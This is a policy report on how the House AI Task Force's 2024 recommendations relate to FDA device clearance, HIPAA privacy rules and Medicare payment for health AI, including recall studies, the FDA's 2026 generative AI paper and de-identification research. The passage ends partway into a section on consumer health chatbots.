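# FDA device clearance, HIPAA and Medicare payment as AI precedents in the 2024 House AI Task Force report

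## What the report says about health care

No single American law governs artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. Companies that sell AI tools to hospitals must follow older rules, most of which Congress and federal agencies wrote with other products in mind. The healthcare chapter of the House task force's December 2024 report on AI policy starts from three sets of these rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with patients' records. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays for only some services.

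### The task force and its principles

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up the task force in February 2024. Each appointed twelve members from the committees with jurisdiction over AI, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024). Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. According to The Ripon Society (2025), Obernolte is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, and the task force met 25 times in 2024.

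The task force's two leaders later said that its members had spoken to more than 100 experts. Some of the people they heard from had a stake in the outcome. The health care panel included a GE HealthCare executive who also chaired the digital health board of AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association. The radiologists' professional body met with congressional offices and sent comments in May.

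The task force adopted its recommendations unanimously, as NOTUS reported in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, but they are not binding. Obernolte told reporters that the report would "only be effective if future Congresses implement some of the recommendations". Published accounts disagree on how many recommendations there are. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 85, while *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes a figure of 89 from the report.

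Seven principles frame the report, and two of them matter most in the healthcare chapter. One is to ask whether an AI problem is new, an old problem that AI has changed, or just an old problem. The members reserved the first label for risks that are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist". A misread scan is an old problem that hospitals and courts have ways of dealing with, while software that keeps changing after a regulator has approved it is much closer to a new one.

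The other principle is sector-specific regulation, which leaves AI to each field's regulator instead of creating a single AI regulator. As quoted by Fox News in *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, sector regulators should "use their existing authority to respond to AI use within their individual domains". Under the two principles together, anyone who wants a new rule has to show that the problem is new, or at least changed, and that the agency in charge cannot already address it.

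### Two findings and five recommendations

The chapter takes up about twenty pages and covers drug development, diagnosis, record-keeping and insurance decisions. It then discusses the obstacles of poor data, opaque models, bias, privacy, systems that cannot exchange records, and liability. *House Task Force on AI Issues Report and Proposes Healthcare Recommendations* (2025), by lawyers at the firm Crowell, summarizes the chapter. It has two key findings, neither about the FDA, HIPAA or Medicare. The first is that AI can potentially cut administrative work and speed up drug development and diagnosis. The second is that the lack of uniform standards for medical data and algorithms makes it hard for systems to work together and share data.

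Those three come in with the recommendations.

| Subject | What the task force wanted to see | What it asked of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, transparent and effective practice | Collaboration on tools; wider access to good health data through voluntary standards, shared data pools and incentives | Keep monitoring the use of predictive technology to approve or deny care, and conduct oversight |
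| Research | Funding through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Maintain support |
| Risk management | Standardized testing, voluntary guidelines, help in meeting HIPAA's requirements, techniques that protect patients' privacy | Explore whether the FDA needs stronger law to monitor AI after it goes on sale |
| Liability | Standards for who answers when AI gets a diagnosis wrong | Examine liability laws |
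| Medicare payment | Payment that suits different kinds of tool and setting | Continue to evaluate new technologies so that benefits recognize the appropriate ones |

The research recommendation in the right-hand column calls for Congress to continue what it already does. The data-sharing measures are steps that policymakers "could" take. The remaining entries call for monitoring, exploring, examining and evaluating, which means the members asked for more study at the points where AI strains the existing regimes.

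The task force wanted AI tools to be "continually and sufficiently monitored for safety, efficacy and reliability" after sale, as quoted in HealthExec's *From Capitol Hill to a hospital near you?*. Regulators call this postmarket surveillance. But the task force asked Congress only to explore whether the law needs strengthening to achieve this. It did not say what the FDA lacks or what a maker should have to report.

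The members said that clinicians are liable when they use AI because they are supposed to treat it as a supplement to their own judgment. They also noted that a federal nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers tools used in decisions about patients' care, makes providers responsible for some of what AI does, rather than the companies that develop it. They did not propose to change that.

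The report covers HIPAA in less depth than FDA device clearance or Medicare payment. It says HIPAA's regulations may need updating to meet the challenges of AI, but recommends no amendment. It cites the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a large processor of medical claims, as a sign of the danger to health data.

The chapter discusses FDA clearance and HIPAA only briefly and makes no sustained argument that either is a good model for AI. They serve as precedents because the members started from existing rules and asked how those might need to be extended, rather than what rules they would write from scratch. The members came closest to holding up health regulation as an example when they suggested that the Department of Commerce and other agencies could learn about reducing AI risks by working with the FDA and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services.

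Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) have since made the argument openly in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*. Before 1976, device makers faced inconsistent rules from state to state. They expect the same problem with AI because, they say, federal oversight is "overlapping albeit incomplete" and some states have responded with consumer-protection laws that do not suit clinical products. This precedent bears on whether the federal government or the states should set the rules, but leaves open whether the FDA's review is any good at judging AI.

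### What brings each regime into play

FDA device clearance, HIPAA and Medicare payment rules each apply under different, largely unrelated conditions, so an AI product does not come under all three just because it relates to health.

Whether the FDA regulates a tool as a medical device depends on its intended use. The law defines a medical device as a tool "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or in affecting the body's structure or function. *Artificial Intelligence in Ocular Oncology* explains that the FDA regulates AI systems that fit this definition. Congress has exempted some software, including some that only informs clinicians. A program that sorts eye photographs for a researcher may need no FDA authorization, but the same program needs it if its maker sells it to detect eye disease in patients. It is then an AI-enabled medical device, meaning one that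 uses AI for some of its functions.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and there are three main routes to market:

- **510(k) clearance** is permission to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The maker's task is mostly one of comparison.
- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no earlier equivalent. Makers of AI that screens for diabetic eye disease have used it. Once the FDA grants it, later makers can point to that device as the equivalent for their own 510(k) submissions.
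- **Premarket approval** is the most demanding route. It applies to high-risk devices, and the maker must supply evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

Whether HIPAA protects health data depends on who holds it. HIPAA protects a blood test result in a hospital's files, but usually not the copy a patient enters into a consumer app, however sensitive the result is and whatever the app's AI does with it.

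Medicare covers a service only if it belongs to a benefit category that Congress has written into law and is "reasonable and necessary" for the patient, commonly called medical necessity. The second requirement effectively excluded many screenings and preventive services until Congress added them to the law over several decades, so an AI tool that looks for disease in people without symptoms may start at a disadvantage.

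Coverage also does not determine the price. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, explained in *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024) that Medicare pays for a covered item either separately or as part of a larger bundle. It added that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, "has been deliberate" in deciding whether to cover software that already has FDA clearance or approval. The House chapter closely follows that sentence.

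FDA clearance, HIPAA and Medicare's payment rules don't all cover the same AI tools. The FDA can clear a tool that Medicare doesn't pay for separately. An insurer's algorithm for approving or refusing treatment is not a medical device, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. But the insurer must follow HIPAA when it feeds patients' records into the algorithm, and it must also follow Medicare's coverage rules if the patients are on Medicare. A health chatbot that consumers pay for themselves can fall outside all three, depending on what its maker claims it does.

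### Reception

The medical industry liked the report and read its recommendations as stronger than they were. AdvaMed commended the task force for "urging" CMS to develop a formal payment pathway for AI-enabled devices. In the passage AdvaMed quoted, the task force argued that because AI reduces the time clinicians spend on a service, "current payment mechanisms cannot adequately reimburse these tools". But the request that follows is for Congress to "continue to evaluate emerging technologies", not for a payment pathway. The American College of Radiology (2024) was more careful, calling the report "nonbinding" and noting the preference for existing agencies over a central AI agency. But its list of the recommendations has the task force "ensuring" safety and transparency in AI that approves or denies care, while the specific request to Congress was to monitor it.

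Outside the industry, opinion on the sectoral approach was split. In the reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, praised it as practical and precise because it targets risks that existing laws do not cover. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families, called it "insufficient". She argued that a regulator that acts after harm has occurred will miss harms that transparency requirements and safer design could have prevented. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the report had "few meaningful policy recommendations" and favored adopting AI even where its benefits are "less than proven".

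Fazlullah's objection applies less well to health care than to most fields, because the FDA reviews many devices before they are sold. It is stronger for software that the FDA never reviews and for what happens to devices after sale.

Three views recur in this argument and in most later writing about health AI. The first, which the task force held, is to keep the existing rules and adjust them. The second is to add new duties, such as regular testing or disclosure, because the existing rules miss too much. The third is to loosen or replace rules that fit AI badly. A bill from Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, takes this third view far. It would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, though the system would still need the state's authorization and the FDA's approval, according to ABC News's *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).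 People can hold different views about different regimes. A device maker, for example, might well want the FDA's rules kept as they are and Medicare's payment rules rewritten.

### In Congress since 2024

Kudrin and colleagues doubted early on that the report would shape legislation, given the incoming Trump administration's preference for light regulation. On health care they have been right so far. By December 2026 Congress had apparently turned none of the five recommendations into law. (The research one is hard to score, because Congress funds the NIH every year anyway.)

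On April 27, 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, to carry out many of the report's recommendations. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) lists objectives ranging from technical standards and research infrastructure to deepfakes and the workforce, but none mentions the FDA, HIPAA or Medicare. Since the task force's own leaders left the health agenda out of these objectives, it was probably not close to passage.

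Congress has taken up health AI through separate hearings and bills. At a House health subcommittee hearing in September 2025, Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat, said she would like to help the FDA but saw no way to do so under the current administration, according to notes by AMCP (2025), a managed care pharmacy group. ModernAction's bill tracker, *Coverage and payment for emerging medical technology*, lists a Health Tech Investment Act in both chambers among the bills on how Medicare should pay for new technology. In February 2026, AdvaMed still complained to federal health officials that payment was unclear, in its response to a request for information on clinical AI (AdvaMed, 2026).

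The recommendation to watch AI in coverage decisions has produced the most activity, including a dispute over a Medicare pilot called WISeR. The pilot uses AI in prior authorization, the practice of requiring approval before treatment. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee took a step toward blocking it (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). On July 16 the Senate voted along party lines to defeat a Democratic attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). More bills arrived in September, some of them on AI in health insurance, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Congress Returns With Sweeping AI Bills Targeting Superintelligence, Health Insurance* (2026).

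In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI, which produces text or images (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing providers responded by reopening the question of liability, which the task force had left to Congress. They want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

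## FDA device clearance: what it catches and what it misses

A company that wants to sell American hospitals software for spotting strokes on brain scans must first get FDA authorization. Few other AI products face a similar requirement. The FDA requires more evidence for riskier devices. After sale, the company must still run a quality system, report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and correct or withdraw faulty devices. Companies start most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm.

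This system handles software updates badly, because software changes far more often than a hip implant does. Normally a maker must file again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The maker can avoid refiling with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker could, for example, retrain its stroke software on images from a new brand of scanner, test it against the agreed threshold and ship it without a new submission.

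The FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized it to, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency extended its existing rules to a new problem and Congress confirmed the arrangement later, which is a good example of the approach the House task force favored.

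### How many devices, and what kind

The task force counted "over 800" authorized AI devices, none of them generative. That count was already low when the report came out, because the FDA's list had reached 950 by August 2024. The list had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Even that figure is approximate, because the FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in its public summaries of each device, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive.

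About three quarters of the AI devices are for radiology. Of the 691 that the FDA had authorized by July 2023, 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 had De Novo classification and three had premarket approval. The FDA is supposed to scale its scrutiny to risk, but almost every AI device so far has needed only a comparison with an older device.

Accounts differ on whether any authorized device is generative. MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a large language model works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such submissions, describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the answer depends on whether the interface alone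 makes a device generative. In November 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough status to a more ambitious product, software that drafts radiology reports using a foundation model, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies can build many products. Breakthrough status brings closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but not permission to sell.

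### Recalls

The best-known evidence against clearance is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025). The study matched the 950 AI-enabled devices then on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of those events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general.

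The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The same authors estimate that 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues also studied recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too fast. Another possible explanation is that big public companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for how many units were in use.

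Recalls are partly a sign that surveillance works, because someone found the fault, often within months, and the maker acted. An AI device program with no recalls would be more worrying than this one. But 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. And 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which clinical testing before sale should catch.

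Recall counts are a poor measure of AI's safety because they include many faults that have nothing to do with AI and leave out some that do. The 113 recalls of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023 include recalls for a cracked probe handle, a weak battery and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. One device accounts for 27 of the 113. Lee and colleagues could not include faults that makers fixed with an ordinary software update. There will also be no recall if software misses more tumors in one hospital's patients than in another's and nobody notices the pattern. The FDA had received reports of harm or malfunction for only 36 of the 691 devices, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 may have worked well, or their failures may have gone unreported because doctors never learned of them, as can happen with a missed tumor.

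### What makers show before sale

The studies of premarket evidence are more troubling than the recall figures, though they also have a weakness. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 55.9%. Among the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, nearly half the summaries omitted the study design and 95.5% omitted the demographics of the patients tested. Six summaries reported a randomized trial, and three reported patient outcomes.

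Researchers can read only what the FDA publishes, and the FDA cautions in a note on its list that the summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, so a study missing from a summary may still have been in the file. That possibility partly excuses the reviewers, but it doesn't help a hospital work out whether a device was tested on people like its own patients.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals instead of relying on the summaries alone. Only 34 of the devices were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for just 12 devices, but 272 of the earlier 691 have some peer-reviewed research behind them. The searches must have used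 very different criteria, so Lunde's exact figures deserve some caution, although every study points in the same direction.

The need for evidence that patients do better depends on the device. Software that measures liver volume doesn't need a mortality trial. But when software sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, its accuracy on old images is weak evidence that patients do better. A 510(k) submission rarely has to show that they do, and the earlier device it relies on may never have had a trial either.

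### Software that never reaches the FDA

None of these studies covers software that the law leaves out. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitor.
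2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

Because of the first criterion, software that reads images can't qualify for the exclusion, which helps explain why radiology dominates the FDA's list. The fourth criterion is the hardest for modern AI to meet, because a doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline that the software cites but can't check the millions of numerical weights that produced it.

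In 2022 the FDA read these criteria strictly. Software that gave a doctor one specific answer, rather than a set of options, generally counted as a device. In January 2026 the agency loosened that reading. It now intends not to enforce device requirements where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Because this is enforcement discretion and the legal definition has not changed, a later FDA could reverse the policy without Congress changing the law.

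One of the task force's own examples is hard to place on either side of the boundary. UC San Diego Health built a model called COMPOSER to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the data in patients' records. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared outcomes in two emergency departments before and after the model was introduced. Deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other improvements over the same period. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device, since a doctor with minutes to act has no time to review the software's reasoning. But the clearance routes are for products that companies put on the market, and it is less settled how far they apply when a hospital writes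 software for its own use.

In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, proposed a separate framework for academic medical centers. There is a decent case for one, because a teaching hospital can test a tool on the patients it will be used on, with the doctors who will use it. Most cleared devices seem to lack that evidence. The case weakens when the tool moves to another hospital with different patients and routines. Any such framework would need a rule for when a tool built in-house becomes a product.

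### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

The FDA clears devices on the assumption that each has a definite job. A generative product can take almost any question, give different answers to the same question, and change when the developer of its foundation model updates that model. The FDA's August 18, 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets out ideas for dealing with these problems in the form of 26 questions. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to any of these ideas.

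The first idea is to grade each software function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence has four levels: giving information, directing someone toward an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

A chatbot that tells people with diabetes how to adjust their long-acting insulin is at the second step on the activity axis, because it directs an action but leaves the patient to carry it out. It is high on the consequences axis, because a wrong dose can do serious damage and the patient probably can't tell that it is wrong. Innolitics notes that a line advising the user to talk to a doctor wouldn't move it down. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the FDA's examples from further along the activity axis, where an AI that prescribes antibiotics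 on its own for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), Utah already lets one company's AI renew common prescriptions and, since October 2026, has let another company's AI issue new ones for acne.

Covington points out that the grid doesn't specify which products count as devices, how much evidence each position on the grid would require, or how the positions correspond to the FDA's three existing risk classes.

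The second idea is to test the software roughly as medicine tests doctors. The first stage, equivalent to an exam, would be a set of benchmarks covering clinical knowledge, safety and performance across different groups of patients. One benchmark would check whether the software recognizes emergencies without sending everyone to the emergency room. The next stage would resemble supervised practice. In the least demanding version, the device maker would run the software on old cases, or alongside real care with its answers hidden from the staff. The most demanding version would be a prospective study. The device maker would test the finished product, not the foundation model by itself.

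The comparison with doctors has limits. Exams work for people partly because someone who can answer hard questions can usually handle easy ones, but this is less reliably true of AI models. A model may also have seen a public benchmark's answers during training, a problem the FDA acknowledges. Lenz (2026) objects more fundamentally, in *Regulating a Moving Target*, that the exam and the supervised practice are essentially new names for testing that device makers already do, and that the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a maker should specify what a generative device is supposed to do.

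Third, and most consequentially, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics argues that this would be both cheaper and safer, because a premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm and its clients stand to gain from cheaper submissions. Lee and colleagues instead suggest requiring prospective testing, or clearances that expire unless the maker produces confirming data.

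The FDA has just turned down a version of this bargain for conventional AI. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked it to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a related device cleared and agreed to monitoring, transparency and training programs. The Taiwanese journalist 康 (2026) reported in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* that the FDA refused on September 17, 2026, a month after the discussion paper. The agency said that neither the company nor the public comments had shown that premarket review was unnecessary. The refusal doesn't strictly contradict the paper, since Harrison.ai wanted to skip a review and the paper contemplates a lighter one. But it would be odd for the FDA to end up trusting monitoring more for generative software, which it understands less well, than for software that flags suspicious spots on scans.

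The last idea concerns foundation models, which device makers often get from other companies and may know little about how they were trained. Under the FDA's proposal, a model's developer could voluntarily file confidential details, such as the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and its commitments to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The weakness is that filing would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

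### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. Almost everyone can support regulation in proportion to risk, so the general statements are not very informative. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

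The groups disagree about who should carry the burden. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, wants the FDA to refine the axes and keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device out of the framework. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access, discourage investment or give foreign competitors the lead in medical AI. Provider groups want developers to answer for safety and performance. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, that dispute will intensify, because more failures will come to light in clinics, in front of doctors who didn't build the product.

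### Does monitoring need a new law?

The task force left this question to Congress, and the FDA expressly set it aside in the discussion paper. The agency can already require reports of harm, order makers to run surveillance studies of certain devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious consequences, and attach conditions to a premarket approval. These powers suit a device that breaks much better than software that slowly gets worse, because with such software there may never be an incident to report.

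The FDA can also organize monitoring without compelling anyone. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In December 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of care, announced an FDA contract to measure that performance (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will recruit hospitals to supply 12 months of data, test some devices in its own laboratory and publish the results on a public dashboard (康, 2026, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that a device that does well in premarket tests may perform very differently in another hospital. The project could supply much of what the recall studies lack, but the hospitals that volunteer are likely to be the ones that already watch their software closely.

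Adding monitoring to the present review probably needs no new law, at least while the monitoring is voluntary. But if monitoring replaced part of that review, the FDA would be letting devices onto the market with less evidence, and it would need a dependable way to remove a device when the maker stops checking it or the results fall short. A 510(k) clearance doesn't expire, and the expiring clearances that Lee and colleagues suggest would probably need an act of Congress. Lenz also thinks the postmarket ideas may require new authority, while the premarket ones seem to fit the existing process. She adds that the FDA has offered before, for other devices, to accept less certainty before marketing in exchange for data collected afterward, but has been reluctant to do so.

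The FDA may not wait for Congress, since it accepted change control plans years before the law mentioned them. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, but Covington warns that formal policy on generative devices could still be months or years away.

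## HIPAA: privacy rules that depend on who holds the data

HIPAA applies only to covered entities and their business associates, as Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act* explains. Covered entities are health plans, providers that bill electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. Business associates are companies that handle patients' records for covered entities, such as billing firms and cloud hosts. Protected health information is identifiable health information that one of these organizations holds.

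The Privacy Rule lets these organizations use and share protected health information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and their own operations. Most other uses, including marketing and the sale of records, require written authorization, with exceptions for purposes such as public health. Outside treatment, staff should generally use only the minimum necessary for the job. Patients have a right to copies of their records. The Security Rule requires organizations to assess risks to electronic records, control access and guard against loss and tampering, but gives them a lot of freedom in how they do it. A third rule requires them to tell patients about breaches.

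Suppose a 52-year-old school bus driver in a small Washington State town tells her doctor that she has started drinking again. The doctor records this in a note that also lists her diabetes and blood pressure. Her legal protection depends on where the note goes next.

### In the hospital's transcription tool

The hospital uses a contractor to run an AI tool that records the visit and drafts the note. HIPAA applies in full. The contractor is a business associate, so the hospital must have a written agreement with it before sending any recordings. The contractor must secure the recordings, report breaches to the hospital and use the data only as the agreement and the Privacy Rule allow. If it passes the audio to another company's foundation model, that company becomes a business associate too. HIPAA doesn't require the driver's consent, because writing up a visit is part of treating her. But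 Washington State generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording.

HIPAA works best in this setting. None of these duties is specific to AI, and they applied in much the same way when hospitals sent tapes to outside typists. According to Mondaq, the task force wanted privacy laws in general to work this way, applying broadly without singling out a technology.

A contractor that wants to use the notes to improve its product is a harder case. The agreement can't let it use the records in ways the hospital itself couldn't, and improving a product for other customers is difficult to describe as a service to this hospital. The usual solution is for the agreement to let the contractor de-identify the notes first.

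### In a training set

The Privacy Rule no longer protects the note once a hospital or its contractor has de-identified it, according to TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The holder can then train a model on it or sell it to someone who will. The regulation, 45 CFR 164.514, allows two methods of de-identification.

The first, called safe harbor, is a checklist. The organization removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

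- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people live in that area
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints
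- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

The second method is expert determination. A qualified person certifies that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone, even by combining the data with other reasonably available information. John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert* quotes the test in full. The regulation gives no number for "very small". The risk depends on who will get the data, so an expert might approve a dataset for a locked research system but not for the open web.

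Under safe harbor, the driver's name, town and visit date must be removed from her note, but her age, diabetes and drinking can stay. Her sex and race can stay too, because neither is on the safe harbor list, although the House report describes de-identification as removing details such as gender or race. A developer can lawfully keep both in a training set and use them to check whether its model works equally well for different groups.

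The report is right that privacy can conflict with representative data, but the conflict comes from de-identification, not from where the report places it. Three-digit ZIP codes hide differences between neighborhoods, which can make health research less accurate, according to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018). Records for the oldest patients omit their exact ages. Under expert determination, an expert may also merge or drop small groups, because three Native American patients with a rare cancer are much easier to identify than three hundred white patients with diabetes. Training data often already represents these small groups poorly.

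Researchers benefit a lot from de-identification. The same survey describes a research competition built on 1,304 records from 296 diabetic patients, which US law would not have permitted without de-identification. Other lawful routes to research data, including pat ​ients' authorization and waivers from a review board, are slower and don't suit collections of millions of notes.

### How well de-identification holds up

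Safe harbor is easy to apply to a table, where names and dates have their own columns, but much harder to apply to doctors' notes. If a note about the driver mentions a bus crash that made the local news, deleting her name won't do much to hide her identity, so software also has to recognize the crash as an identifying detail.

Software also misses plain names. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one AI model trained on a standard collection of hospital notes found 39% of the names in a different collection of nursing notes, while older dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool that did well elsewhere will do well on its own notes. The strongest general language models might do better, but they mostly run on outside companies' servers, and hospitals' policies and data agreements often forbid sending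 notes there.

Published accuracy scores for de-identification software may also be too high. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a language model with prompts written for a particular institution found identifiers that both the software and the reference answers used to score it had missed. Deleting more text can remove medical facts along with the identifiers, a loss that *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) set out to measure.

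A name left in a note identifies the patient directly, but most re-identification takes more work. In *DIRI* (2024), Morris, Campion and colleagues used a language model to try to match each redacted note to its patient. It succeeded for 9% of notes even after the most effective of three de-identification tools had processed them. An outsider would need detailed medical information about a pool of candidate patients, which few people outside hospitals and insurers have. A 9% chance of re-identification by someone who has that information is hard to call a "very small" risk.

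Safe harbor protects privacy less well as matching software improves, because its list of identifiers to remove stays the same. Expert determination can account for better software if someone repeats the assessment, since the result depends on what a recipient could do with the data. HIPAA doesn't prohibit a buyer not covered by the law from re-identifying the people in a dataset, though contracts often do, and California bans it with some exceptions.

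HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to ask or pay the driver before it de-identifies her note and sells it for AI training, and she can't withdraw the note afterward. The argument for this rule is that asking everyone would shrink the data and skew it toward people who agree. That is a decent argument for medical research in the public interest but a weaker one for a company's product. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who now chairs the Senate health committee, addressed both patient choice and payment for data used to develop AI in a 2024 report, which Crowell & Moring's *Senate HELP Committee Ranking Member Issues Health Data Privacy Policy Recommendations* (2024) summarizes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, went further in comments to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), urging it to stop prioritizing faster AI adoption in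 clinical care and to promote protections for patients instead (EPIC, 2026).

### In a consumer chatbot

Now the driver downloads her note, can't understand it, and pastes it into a chatbot. HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the chatbot company's, because the company is working for her, not the hospital.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. The dedicated health service it announced there lets users upload medical records and connect fitness apps. OpenAI promises extra encryption and says it keeps health chats separate and doesn't train its models on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

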